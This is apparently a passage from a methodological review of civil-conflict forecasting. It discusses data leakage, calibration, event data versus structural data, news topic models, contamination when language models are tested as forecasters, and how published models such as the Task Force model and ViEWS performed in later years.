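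Random splits are risky for countries observed over time, even without missing data. If Mali in 1974 is in one of ten random test folds, there is about an 80% chance that both Mali in 1973 and Mali in 1975 are in the training data. Income, population and terrain are almost the same in all three years, so a flexible algorithm can fit the particular country and decade instead of a pattern that holds elsewhere. The problem is worse with monthly data, because neighbouring months are even more alike. Testing on years later than the training data avoids this problem and is closer to what a forecaster does.

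Readers could not have found most of these errors from the papers alone. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found the problems only by reading the article alongside its code, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that none of the leakage they found in civil war research was visible in the text.

### Downsampling, class weights and calibration

Muchlinski and colleagues' random forest also used downsampling, which discards many of the years without an onset before fitting. This is case-control sampling with a different purpose. King and Zeng wanted to collect less data, while users of machine learning already have the data and want to stop the algorithm from predicting "no onset" everywhere. Class weights have a similar effect, but they keep every year and count each onset many times.

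Both methods inflate the probabilities. Suppose that one branch of a tree ends in 100 country-years, 3 of them with an onset, so the estimated risk should be 3%. To balance 116 onsets against 7,024 quiet years, each onset needs a weight of about 61. The weighted share of onsets in the branch is then

(61 × 3) / (61 × 3 + 97) = 65%

Downsampling also gives 65% on average, because it keeps one quiet year in 61 and so leaves about 1.6 quiet years for every 3 onsets. Prior correction divides the odds by 61, which turns the 65% back into 3%. This correction is only approximate for a forest, because a forest averages many trees, so the forecaster should also check calibration on data with the natural share of onsets.

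The published forest's forecasts were not corrected, and Yu Wang calculated that they averaged 33.6%, although only 1.6% of the country-years had an onset. Taken literally, they imply about 2,400 civil wars instead of 116.

With a cut point of 50%, logistic regression predicts no onsets, because almost no country reaches that risk in a single year. Muchlinski and colleagues called the complaint about false alarms misleading because logistic regression avoids them in this way, but it does predict onsets when the cut point is lower. In Chiba and Gleditsch's study, a logistic model with a cut point of 1% caught more than half of the onsets of territorial war. After balancing, a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 1.6%, the base rate.

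A count such as "nine onsets against none" is weak evidence for comparing two algorithms unless their cut points represent the same risk. Muchlinski and colleagues are right that AUC is a fairer comparison because it needs no cut point, but it does not protect against leakage.

### The dispute over theory and event data

Blair and Sambanis asked whether theory can improve forecasts. Most forecasters combine the more than 300 event types in ICEWS into a few groups, which Blair and Sambanis considered too broad to represent any particular theory. They instead built a small "escalation model" from event types that theories of conflict treat as steps towards or away from civil war.

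They reported an AUC of 0.82 for forecasts of the next month and 0.85 for the next six months, and some versions reached as high as 0.92. In their tests, the small model did better than four more mechanical alternatives and than models based on countries' structural traits. They concluded that data on process can substitute for data on structure over short periods. They also registered in advance a list of the 30 countries at highest risk and later checked it against events in the first half of 2016.

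Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reran the analysis and made three main criticisms:

- Blair and Sambanis had calculated AUC from smoothed ROC curves. With ordinary curves, several of the mechanical alternatives did better than the escalation model.
- They had built two of the structural alternatives incorrectly, so the comparison with structure was unreliable.
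- They had scored the 2016 forecasts by whether a country had a civil war, not by whether one began. A country already at war could then count as a successful forecast of an onset.

An ordinary ROC curve is a staircase that rises once for each onset, or for each group of tied onsets. A smoothed curve replaces the staircase with a formula, often by assuming that the scores follow normal distributions. Smoothing could reverse a comparison. As an invented example, suppose the scores of quiet months follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two models give ten onsets the following scores.

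| | Scores of the ten onsets | Ordinary AUC | AUC from fitted bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Nine at 2, one at −4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Model B | All at 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Model A ranks nine onsets above almost every quiet month but ranks one far too low. When a bell curve is fitted to Model A's scores, that single miss increases their estimated spread, so the model's AUC drops below Model B's.

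Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that smoothing was a minor technical question and that using ordinary curves was just as subjective. They extended their analysis to other measures and versions of the models, and reported that the escalation model performed as well as or better than the alternatives.

The critics have the better argument about smoothing, because a smoothed curve requires an assumption that the ordinary curve doesn't. But the escalation model could still be about as good as its rivals, which would be useful because a small model is easier to understand and maintain. If the choice of curve determines which model scores higher, the evidence doesn't clearly show which is better.

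The two sides disagree less about theory than the titles of their papers suggest. Beger, Morgan and Ward accept that theory can be important in forecasting, and Blair and Sambanis call its value a hypothesis to test.

### What event predictors add at different horizons

Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) argued that structural variables mainly help produce statistical significance and that event data are more useful for forecasting when onsets will occur. The AUCs reported by each side of this debate don't show how much event data improve a good structural model.

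Chiba and Gleditsch compared three logistic regression models using monthly data. The first, a structural model, includes population, income, democracy, time since the last conflict and inequality between ethnic groups. The second adds counts of hostile acts between the government and its opponents, and the third uses event data alone. The models let the effect of the counts change over time to account for growth in news coverage.

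The table shows AUCs from two tests. In the first, Chiba and Gleditsch repeatedly split the months from 1996 to 2012 at random into four parts. In the second, they used models fitted to those years to rank countries by risk over 2013 and 2014.

| Test | Cause of the war | Structure only | Structure and events | Events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Territory | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.693 |
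| Random splits | Control of government | 0.819 | 0.863 | 0.660 |
| 2013–2014 | Territory | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.636 |
| 2013–2014 | Control of government | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.592 |

Models using only event data did much worse than models using only structural predictors in every test. One reason is that event counts alone cannot be used to tell a riot from the start of a rebellion. For example, the events-only model gave Australia a fairly high risk in 2005 because of the Cronulla riots, in which surfers and young men of Middle Eastern origin clashed in a Sydney suburb. The structural predictors help show that such clashes were unlikely to become a civil war.

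Adding event predictors to the structural ones changed the AUC by between −0.016 and +0.044. The largest gain was for wars over control of the government, where the structural model was weaker, but this gain did not hold in 2013 and 2014. The random splits put neighbouring months in both training and test data, though this would benefit a logistic regression with at most a few dozen coefficients much less than a random forest. Judging by its Brier scores, the test on later years probably included fewer than ten onsets of each kind, so the differences between models in that test could easily be due to chance.

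Part of the apparent gain on the fitted data also comes from scoring the models on different country-months. ICEWS has no domestic events for the United States, so the models with events cover fewer country-months and, for wars over control of the government, omit one of the 73 onsets. An onset to which a model gave a typical risk of 0.2% adds about 12 points to the AIC, where lower is better. Adding counts of material conflict appeared to cut the AIC from 888 to 829, but omitting that onset may explain a fifth or more of the improvement. A fair comparison requires scoring the models on the same country-months.

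These results seem to contradict Blair and Sambanis, whose escalation model used event data to forecast a month ahead with an AUC of 0.82. Blair and Sambanis's more specific event types may explain the difference, and Chiba and Gleditsch suggest that finer distinctions could help. But the two studies used different test periods and lists of onsets, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.66 does not measure the value of more specific event types.

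For horizons of three to six months, there is weaker evidence that event data improve forecasts based on structural predictors. In *Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012) combined event and structural predictors to forecast five kinds of crisis three months ahead in 29 Asian, Pacific and Indian Ocean countries. They reported that the forecasts were about as accurate on new data as on the data used to fit the models. In *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) made a similar claim for forecasts six months ahead. Chiba and Gleditsch object that the 2013 model appears to predict whether a month has conflict, not whether a conflict begins. Much of its accuracy may therefore come from wars already under way.

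Blair and Sambanis's AUC was slightly higher for six-month windows than for one-month windows. A six-month window contains more onsets, and a forecast counts as correct even if its timing is off by several months, so the higher AUC doesn't mean that events become more informative with time.

Forecasts for a year or more can also use information from after the forecast period begins. Chiba and Gleditsch's forecast for January to December 2015 used event data up to December 2015, and Mozambique's high risk reflected clashes from April onwards, so nobody could have issued that forecast in January. If they calculated the 2013 and 2014 risks in the same way, the AUCs for those years do not measure forecasts two years ahead either.

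Researchers who forecast further ahead tend to rely on slower data. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) estimate the risk of an adverse regime transition within two years for 169 countries. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* defines such a transition as a drop of at least one step on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy, which is broader than the Task Force's adverse regime change. About 4% of countries, or roughly seven of the 169, undergo one in any two-year period. Morgan and colleagues combine several models that use V-Dem's ratings of political institutions and other sources, and report good accuracy in test forecasts. This suggests that two years' warning is feasible for gradual declines such as those in Hungary and Poland, but does not test whether event data would help.

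The strongest recent comparison across forecast horizons uses small areas rather than countries. *The Currents of Conflict* (Von der Maase, 2025) forecasts which squares of Africa about 50 kilometres wide will have conflict deaths in each of 36 months. Its model uses only the location, timing and size of past violence. It did better over the first three months than the best combined model of ViEWS, a conflict early-warning system with hundreds more predictors, but ViEWS was slightly better when averaged over all 36 months.

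Recent violence seems to provide most of the useful information for forecasting the next few months, while other predictors matter more for forecasts further ahead. But the test includes places where existing fighting continued, so the result may not hold for new onsets.

Bazzi and colleagues forecast violence one year ahead within Colombia and Indonesia. They found that detailed histories of different types of violence worked best overall, but rich social and economic data did nearly as well when used instead. Neither kind of data helped much in predicting new outbreaks.

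## News text and language models as forecasters of outbreaks after long peace

Outbreaks after a long peace are so rare that a model can fail to predict them and still have a high AUC, as could happen in a hypothetical dataset of 100 outbreaks and 10,000 quiet country-months.

| | Outbreaks | Quiet months |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in the past ten years | 95 | 2,000 |
| At least ten years of peace | 5 | 8,000 |

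Suppose a model gives every country in the first row the same high score and every country in the second row the same low score. Its scores don't show which violent country will relapse or which peaceful one will break down. But if we pair each outbreak with each quiet month, the model ranks 76% of the pairs correctly, because the outbreak is in the first row and the quiet month is in the second. It ranks 1% incorrectly and ties on the other 23%. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is 0.875.

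If a better model also ranked all five outbreaks after long peace above every quiet month in the peaceful countries, its AUC would be 0.895. A researcher who looked only at this overall score could easily dismiss the improvement as noise, although it is the one that matters most for prevention.

Recent violence predicts further violence because many wars pause without ending. Armed groups keep their weapons during a lull, and ceasefires break down. After ten years of peace, a country has no recent violence to base a forecast on, so the AUC of Mueller and Rauh's model based on past violence falls from 0.92 to 0.53. To do better, a model needs predictors that change even in peaceful countries, and several researchers have looked for them in newspaper text.

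### Counting words about tension

The simplest way to use news without coding events is to count words. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension for each country by counting the news items that contained words on a fixed list. The items came from the Google News Archive, which held more than 60 million pages according to *Saving Human Lives* (2014).

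Conflict-related news increased dramatically before the 200 or more wars since 1900 in the data. The index improved forecasts more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars. Chadefaux reports predicting onsets "with up to 85% confidence", which is hard to interpret as either precision or recall. A conference abstract by Chadefaux reports more clearly that the model forecast over 70% of large wars and gave false alarms in 16% of observations. If a large war followed 2% of observations, about 8% of the model's warnings would be correct, close to the Task Force's 7%.

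A fixed list of terms can miss the vocabulary of new kinds of conflict, and it ignores everything else in the news, including signs that a country is stable.

### Turning articles into topic shares

A topic model uses the whole text. Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a type of topic model, to more than 700,000 articles about 185 countries, published since 1975 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist*. The articles contained about 900,000 distinct words and short phrases, not counting the most common and the rarest. No regression could use so many predictors with so few onsets, so Mueller and Rauh reduced the words and phrases to 15 topics.

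A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word. One topic might give high probabilities to "soldier" and "attack", and another to "game" and "win". The software finds these lists itself, and the researchers name them afterwards. Each article is a mixture of topics. If ηₘₖ is the share of topic k in article m, and φₖ(w) is the probability of word w in topic k, then the chance that any given word in the article is w is

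P(w) = ηₘ₁φ₁(w) + ηₘ₂φ₂(w) + … + ηₘₖφₖ(w)

with one term for each of the K topics. Suppose that "attack" makes up 2% of the words in a conflict topic and 0.5% of those in a sport topic. In an article that is 70% sport and 30% conflict, perhaps about a violent football match, "attack" has a probability of 0.95%.

At the start, both the topics and the shares are unknown. The software assigns every word in every article to a random topic, then goes back over the words many times. At each word it draws a new topic, choosing topic k with a probability proportional to

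(nₘₖ + α) · (nₖᵥᵥ + β) / (nₖ + Vβ)

nₘₖ is the number of other words in the article that currently belong to topic k. In the second bracket, nₖᵥᵥ is the number of times the same word belongs to topic k in the whole collection, and nₖ is the total number of words in that topic. V is the number of distinct words, and α and β are small constants that stop any probability from being zero.

The model therefore tends to assign a word to a topic that is already common in the article and already includes other occurrences of that word. If 20 other words in an article belong to the conflict topic and 5 to the sport topic, and α is 3.33 as in Mueller and Rauh's model, "attack" is about eleven times as likely to be assigned to the conflict topic as to the sport topic. After many passes, words that often occur together end up in the same topic.

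Mueller and Rauh then average the shares over all articles about country i in year t:

θᵢₜ = (Σ ηₘNₘ + α) / (Σ Nₘ + Kα)

where Nₘ is the number of words in article m. With 15 topics, Kα is 50. If a country had only 50 words of coverage, all about conflict, its conflict share would be 53%. With 5,000 such words it would be 99%. The formula thus prevents a single short article from producing an extreme value. Because the predictor is a share, it also depends less on the total volume of news than an event count does.

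They re-estimated the topics for each forecast year, using only text published by then, so the vocabulary could change. "Serb" and "Gulf" were among the top words of one conflict topic in 1995, but "Taliban" and "insurgent" had replaced them by 2015.

### Predicting when conflict starts within a country

Mueller and Rauh wanted to know whether the topics could predict when a given country would have a conflict, as well as which countries were prone to one. They fitted this regression:

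yᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = a + bᵢ + θᵢₜ · β + error

The outcome y is 1 if a conflict begins in the next year, and the constant bᵢ captures country i's average risk. They fitted the model to data through a given year, forecast the following year, and repeated this for 1996 to 2014. They scored the forecasts with bᵢ included (the overall model) and with it left out (the within-country model). They also rebuilt models from earlier studies in the same form. The table gives the AUCs for civil war and for armed conflict, which requires only 25 battle deaths in a year.

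| Predictors | Civil war, overall | Civil war, within | Armed conflict, overall | Armed conflict, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Event data, economics and politics | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Economics and politics | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Word counts, past conflict and institutions | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Country constants only | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

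In the last row, a model that uses only how often each country has had an onset scores 0.81 for civil war, higher than three models with real predictors. Without the constants, most of the models lose much of their accuracy, but the topic model loses little.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other predictors because not all the original studies used linear regressions with country constants. The word counts predicted the timing of civil wars better when Mueller and Rauh removed the political variables used alongside them. Mueller and Rauh's news collection was also far smaller than Chadefaux's. The 0.45 is therefore weak evidence about word counts, though the topics still outperformed them in the fairer test without the political variables.

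Country constants reduce forecast accuracy most in countries with no previous conflict. For first onsets, leaving out the constants raises the topic model's AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 for civil war and from 0.61 to 0.70 for armed conflict. In the forecast for 2011, the overall model assigned the highest risks of civil war to five countries with repeated past onsets, including Colombia and Chad. The within-country model ranked Libya and Syria much higher than the overall model did, but only about one in ten of its warnings was correct.

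Much of the useful information came from topics other than conflict. When Mueller and Rauh removed the conflict topics and rescaled the others, the within-country AUC for civil war fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. News about courts and trials, for example, became scarcer in the year before a conflict, even after they allowed for changes in other topics. A list of tension words therefore misses part of the signal, though the decline in court news doesn't show that working courts prevent wars.

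The topics also predicted large refugee movements, which the United Nations records through its own staff and local agents. The topics are therefore less likely to be predicting only what newspapers will report next.

### Accuracy after ten years of peace

In their later study of the "hard problem", Mueller and Rauh switched to monthly forecasts and used more than four million articles. Most came from BBC Monitor, which translates local media from over 150 countries. They summarized the text as 30 topics and made the forecasts with a random forest. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they estimated the topics and fitted the forest using only earlier data.

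They also gave the forest a "stock" of each topic, a running sum in which each month counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it. News from three months ago has about half the weight of current news (0.8³ = 0.51). For the public forecasts at conflictforecast.org, Mueller, Rauh and Seimon also weight each month by its number of words, so a month with very little news hardly affects the stock (*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, 2024).

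The next table compares AUCs for all outbreaks with those for outbreaks after ten years without a conflict death.

| Predictors | All, next month | After long peace, next month | After long peace, next 3 months | After long peace, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

News text seems to add no accuracy to forecasts based on past violence when they are judged on all outbreaks, but it provides nearly all of the accuracy after long peace. Text became the better predictor about 30 months after the last violence.

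The 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.86. An interval that wide suggests that the test contains only a few dozen outbreaks after long peace, despite covering more than 15 years. Mueller and Rauh also tried structural predictors based on those of Goldstone and colleagues. On the cases with both kinds of data, these had an AUC of 0.69 after long peace (interval 0.54 to 0.84), compared with 0.82 for text (0.73 to 0.90). Text is probably better, but the intervals overlap, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

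The random forest can use both past violence and news topics because its trees usually split first on the time since the last violence and then on topics. A topic can therefore have different effects in peaceful and recently violent countries. A lasso regression can't capture this difference because it gives each predictor a fixed weight. When Mueller and Rauh added past violence to the text predictors, the lasso's AUC for outbreaks after long peace fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

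A model with an AUC of 0.79 can still produce mostly false alarms when outbreaks are rare. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is about 0.2%. If scores for months with and without outbreaks are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with a 20% false-alarm rate would catch about 62% of these outbreaks. Only about 0.6% of the warnings would be correct, or around 160 false alarms for each correct warning.

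The usefulness of such warnings depends on what people do with them. Mueller and Rauh assume that an outbreak costs $100 billion, and that a month of prevention costs $1 billion and works one time in four. Prevention is then worthwhile if the risk of an outbreak exceeds 4%, since 4% × 25% × $100 billion is $1 billion. This threshold is 20 times the usual risk after long peace. In the published version of their article, Mueller and Rauh estimate that prevention on these terms would save $13 trillion. But most of the interventions in their simulation are in countries with recent violence, so the estimate is weak evidence of what prevention would save in long-peaceful ones.

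In the working paper, the estimated risks for Tunisia and Cameroon were above the threshold for a long time before violence began. The model gave no warning for Belarus, where UCDP recorded an outbreak in August 2020. Lesotho's risk rose in 2014 during a political crisis that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no conflict deaths, so the case counts as a false alarm. An analyst concerned about coups might well have wanted that warning.

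The outcome is also broader than civil war. A single death counts as an outbreak, so an outbreak after long peace can be an isolated terrorist attack. For outbreaks with at least 50 deaths in a month, a model using text has an AUC of 0.81 after ten years without such a month, and one using past violence has 0.83. Past violence does better on this test because a country counted as peaceful may have had smaller clashes, which often precede larger ones.

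Walterskirchen (2026), in *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning*, compared conflict and sentiment dictionaries, word scaling, topic models and a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The study concludes that the choice of method should depend on the available text and the other predictors.

Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, object that topic shares discard most of what an article says, such as which armed group is threatening which. They trained language models on news reports to forecast whether violence between two armed actors would rise, fall or stay level, and report that these models forecast better than models based on past conflict. However, they studied the 25 pairs of actors with the most news coverage, all already in conflict, so their results concern escalation and not new outbreaks.

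### When a model already knows the outcome

A general-purpose language model can answer a forecasting question without special training. Testing it on past events is risky because its training data may include the outcomes. Suppose a researcher asks a model whose training data run to October 2023 whether violence in Ethiopia would rise in November 2020, when the war in Tigray began. The training data almost certainly include reports of that war, and telling the model to ignore everything after October 2020 does not remove what it learned from them.

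A language model with no forecasting skill can still score well if it has memorized past outbreaks. Suppose a model has memorized 60% of the outbreaks in the test and ranks them above every quiet month, but ranks the other outbreaks no better than chance. Its AUC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, about the same as the news model's score after long peace. Vaguer memories can also raise the score, because a model that has learned only that Ethiopia had a major war in the 2020s may give the country a higher risk for the whole period.

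The most direct safeguard is to ask only about events that happened after the training data ended. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a general forecasting study, did this with 100 questions that resolved at the end of 2024 and models whose training data stopped in July 2024 or earlier.

This requires knowing when the training data end, but some developers don't publish a date, and asking the model is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates developers publish, the dates models give when asked, and estimates from tests of what the models know.

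The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, for example, had a self-reported training cut-off of September 2023, but the test put it at July 2024. A researcher who relied on the self-reported date could have tested the model on ten months of events already covered in its training data.

Any news in the prompt must also predate the forecast, and so must the training data of any model that researchers adapt. Croicu and von der Maase's training period ended in December 2021, but one of their two forecasting models builds on Mistral 7B, which was released in 2023 and may have been trained on reports from the test period. Their other model avoids this problem because it builds on DeBERTa, which was released in 2020. Publishing forecasts before the events is safer still, because no model can have been trained on the outcomes.

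### Tests of language models on escalation

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to forecast escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran for each month from 2020 to 2024. The paper's link for GPT-4 leads to GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. If the study used GPT-4o, the outcomes for 46 of the 60 months could have been in its training data.

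The scores were poor anyway. GPT-4 was right in 75% of months in Sudan, but its average recall across the four labels was exactly 25%, which is what giving the same label every month would produce. Adding three months of news and conflict data seemed to help in Israel, but GPT-4's scores there with the added data match, to four decimal places, LLaMA-2's scores without it, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

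Two tests from 2026 have less overlap between their test cases and the models' training data. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* tests forecasts of whether conflict deaths in a country over 30 days will exceed 130% of their recent level. Its test set has 660 cases from 22 countries, 20% of them escalations. The cases are the latest 40% of each country's months up to February 2026, so nearly all fall after GPT-4o's training data ends. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

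| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, given country and date | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, given country and date | 0.333 |
| Always forecasting escalation | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, also given recent event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, also given recent event counts | 0.168 |

The language models' forecasts mostly matched countries' reputations. Llama forecast escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little press coverage per conflict event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o forecast no escalation in any of 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023.

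The first comparison with logistic regression is unequal, because the regression had detailed figures on recent deaths and the language models had only a name and a date. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* partly addresses this by adding three months of event counts to the question, which made both language models worse overall. But these counts are less informative than the regression's data, which included deaths in the latest two weeks.

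In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave language models much more information. They asked the models whether deaths in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, all in continuing conflicts, would exceed 130% of their recent level in the next 14 days. Each question came with conflict statistics, economic indicators, news topics and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. The 310 test cases run from late 2023 to early 2026, and 21% were escalations.

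Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 0.278 when it answered once. Asking it to reflect on its answer raised this to about 0.30. The best method, which scored 0.379, was to have the model name the main source of uncertainty, such as conflicting reports, and then to give it an instruction suited to that problem.

Always forecasting escalation would score 0.347 on these cases, higher than five of the six methods that Nemkova and Indukuri tried. The confidence interval for the best method, 0.322 to 0.436, includes 0.347. That method's recall of 68% implies that about 26% of its warnings were correct, only slightly above the 21% expected from random warnings.

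Results also vary widely between countries. Nemkova and Albert's *Agentic Multilingual NLP for Conflict Forecasting from Open-Source Text Streams* reports preliminary F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.55 across seven countries for the basic version of a system that forecasts conflict and unrest from news.

These scores are weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both date from 2024 and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. They are even weaker evidence about forecasting onsets, because escalations made up about a fifth of the cases in both 2026 tests, roughly 100 times the monthly rate of outbreaks after ten years of peace.

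A leak-free test on such outbreaks would be slow. If 100 countries have been at peace for ten years and each has a monthly risk of 0.2%, we should expect two or three outbreaks a year. It would take about 20 years after a model's training data end to collect 50, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Researchers could get an answer sooner by training models only on text from before a chosen date, as Mueller and Rauh do with topic models, and testing them on the decades that followed.

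## How published models and forecasts fared in later years

Testing a published model on later events is the surest way to keep the outcomes from influencing the model. Several models of instability and war are now old enough to test this way. The best known did much worse in its second decade than in its first.

### The Task Force's model after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, applied the four-predictor model of Goldstone and colleagues to ten more years of data. The table shows how many onsets occurred in the 20% of country-years with the highest estimated risk. The counts are those that match the published percentages.

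| | 1995 to 2004 | 2005 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets in the top fifth | 18 | 6 |
| Onsets elsewhere | 3 | 11 |
| Recall | 85.7% | 35.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 64–97% | 14–62% |

A random ranking would put about 20% of onsets in the top fifth. With 17 onsets, it would do at least as well as the model about 11% of the time, so the second decade's results are only weak evidence that the ranking was still informative.

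Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings do not explain the decline. The uprisings would be an obvious explanation because they occurred in autocracies, while the model's riskiest category is the partial democracy with factionalism. But the counts also make this explanation unlikely, since we would have to leave out ten of the eleven onsets that the model missed to bring recall back to 85.7%.

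Accuracy also varied a lot in earlier periods and was highest from 1995 to 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues used for their test.

Bowlsby and colleagues, including Erica Chenoweth, re-tested two other models: Chenoweth and Ulfelder's 2017 model of nonviolent uprisings, and the model of armed conflict that Hegre and others published in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (2013). The accuracy of both also changed over time, though not in the same pattern as the Task Force's model.

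### Why accuracy fell

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If recall had been the same in both decades, a gap this wide would appear only about 0.2% of the time. However, that calculation assumes that nobody used the first decade to choose the model. Goldstone and colleagues already knew about most of that decade's onsets when they chose their predictors, so they may have picked the model partly because it fit those years.

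As a rough calculation, suppose that the model's true recall was 60% throughout. A model fixed in advance would then catch at least 18 of 21 onsets about 1% of the time. The best of 20 equally good and independent models would do so about 20% of the time. Real candidate models share predictors, so the chance would be lower for 20 of them, but the Task Force tried far more than 20. Selection could therefore account for much of the first decade's success. It explains less of the second decade's results, because a model with a true recall of 60% would catch six or fewer of 17 onsets only about 3% of the time.

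Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, which could explain the low second figure. However, a general change in the causes of unrest should have worsened the performance of all three models at about the same time, and this did not happen. The causes of each kind of event could still have changed separately.

Measurement error could also have contributed to the model's lower accuracy in later years. Coders who knew how the 1990s turned out may have been quicker to label regimes as factional if they later became unstable, which would have inflated the model's measured accuracy for that decade. Coders had less hindsight for later years, and some of their codes were already out of date when the forecast was due, as with Thailand in 2006. The size of this effect is unknown.

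Most plausibly, selection raised the first figure, and a real change, along with some bad luck, lowered the second. Whatever the exact mixture, forecasters should not have expected a recall of 85.7% in the following decade.

### Nine years of conflict forecasts

In 2011, *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* gave a probability of conflict for every country in every year to 2050. Such forecasts are published less often than models.

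The team used past data to estimate the chances that a conflict would begin, continue or end in a given year, then ran simulations based on those estimates. Each simulation drew an outcome for every country in the first forecast year, added it to the history of that country and its neighbours, and moved on to the next year. Population and education followed projections from the United Nations and a research institute. A country's forecast probability of war in 2017, for example, is the share of simulations in which it is at war that year.

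Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk scored the forecasts for 2010 to 2018 in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (2021). Their short summary, *Can We Predict Civil War?* (2021), gives the main figures. The table compares these figures with those from the original test, which used data up to 2000 to forecast 2007 to 2009.

| | Original test, 2007–2009 | Published forecasts, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, warning at 30% | 79% | Nearly 70% |
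| False-alarm rate, warning at 30% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Recall, warning at 50% | Not given | 30% |
| False-alarm rate, warning at 50% | Not given | 0.6% |

Recall fell, but so did false alarms, which suggests that the model gave fewer warnings without necessarily ranking countries any worse. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the original figures imply an AUC of 0.94, close to the published 0.937. The later figures imply an AUC between about 0.92 and 0.95, so by this measure the forecasts held up well for nine years.

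The forecasts held up partly because they predicted whether a country would have a conflict in a given year, which is easier than predicting whether a new one would begin. A war already under way in 2009 that never stopped gave the model nine chances to be right. In an invented example with 100 country-years of conflict, 85 continue an old war and 15 begin a new one. A model that catches 80% of the continuing wars and 10% of the new ones has an overall recall of 69.5%, about the same as the published recall.

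A higher base rate also raises precision. If 15% of country-years have a conflict, a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5% give a precision of 78%. At the Task Force's base rate of 1.9%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 28%.

Nygård and colleagues acknowledge that although the model separates countries that have civil wars from those that never do, it often cannot predict when a war will start. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011, and it included no measure of political upheaval that could have picked them up. It did better on Burkina Faso, where it forecast a conflict in 2015, and on the end of the war in Sri Lanka. It also identified most of the small conflicts that later killed more than 1,000 people in a year, such as those in Niger and the Central African Republic. According to Hegre and colleagues, it was generally better at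 forecasting major than minor conflict, and it failed to predict some broad regional shifts.

The evidence suggests the forecasts are good enough to show which countries need long-term attention. Nygård and colleagues go further, concluding that they are good enough to use for preventing wars. But the model was weak on timing, which a government needs to know when deciding where to send mediators next spring. The irregular leadership forecasts of 2014 and 2015 had a similar problem, since Yemen dropped down the ranking just before its president resigned.

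### ViEWS and the search for onsets

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS or VIEWS), run by Uppsala University and PRIO, is the longest-running public system that explicitly aims to forecast new conflicts as well as ongoing ones. It has published monthly forecasts since mid-2018, at first only for Africa, each covering the next 36 months. PRIO's *VIEWS* describes the current output as a predicted number of deaths in state-based conflict, meaning conflict in which a government is one of the parties.

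Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *ViEWS2020*, report that the first version of ViEWS overestimated the risk that conflicts would continue, for instance in Sudan in 2017 and 2018, and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful, such as Eritrea. Very few of its predicted probabilities were below 5% or above 75%.

To fix this, the team rebuilt the system for countries from 16 models. Some use slow-moving traits such as political institutions, poverty and health, which the team expected to matter most a couple of years ahead. Others are meant to detect early signs of tension from protests, elections, the risk of a coup, drought and the monthly warnings of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. Several use the history of violence in the country and its neighbours. The team weights the models by ensemble Bayesian model averaging, the method Beger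 and colleagues used for leadership changes. Because the team fits each model separately for each lead time, a model can have a large weight in next month's forecast and a small one in the forecast for three years ahead.

One of the 16 models directly forecasts onsets, defined as the first month in two years with at least 25 battle deaths. It is poor at forecasting conflict in general, because most months of conflict are not onsets. Including such specialised models in the older unweighted average made it harder to distinguish safe countries from dangerous ones. Hegre and colleagues found that including this model in a weighted average improved forecasts of new and re-emerging conflicts.

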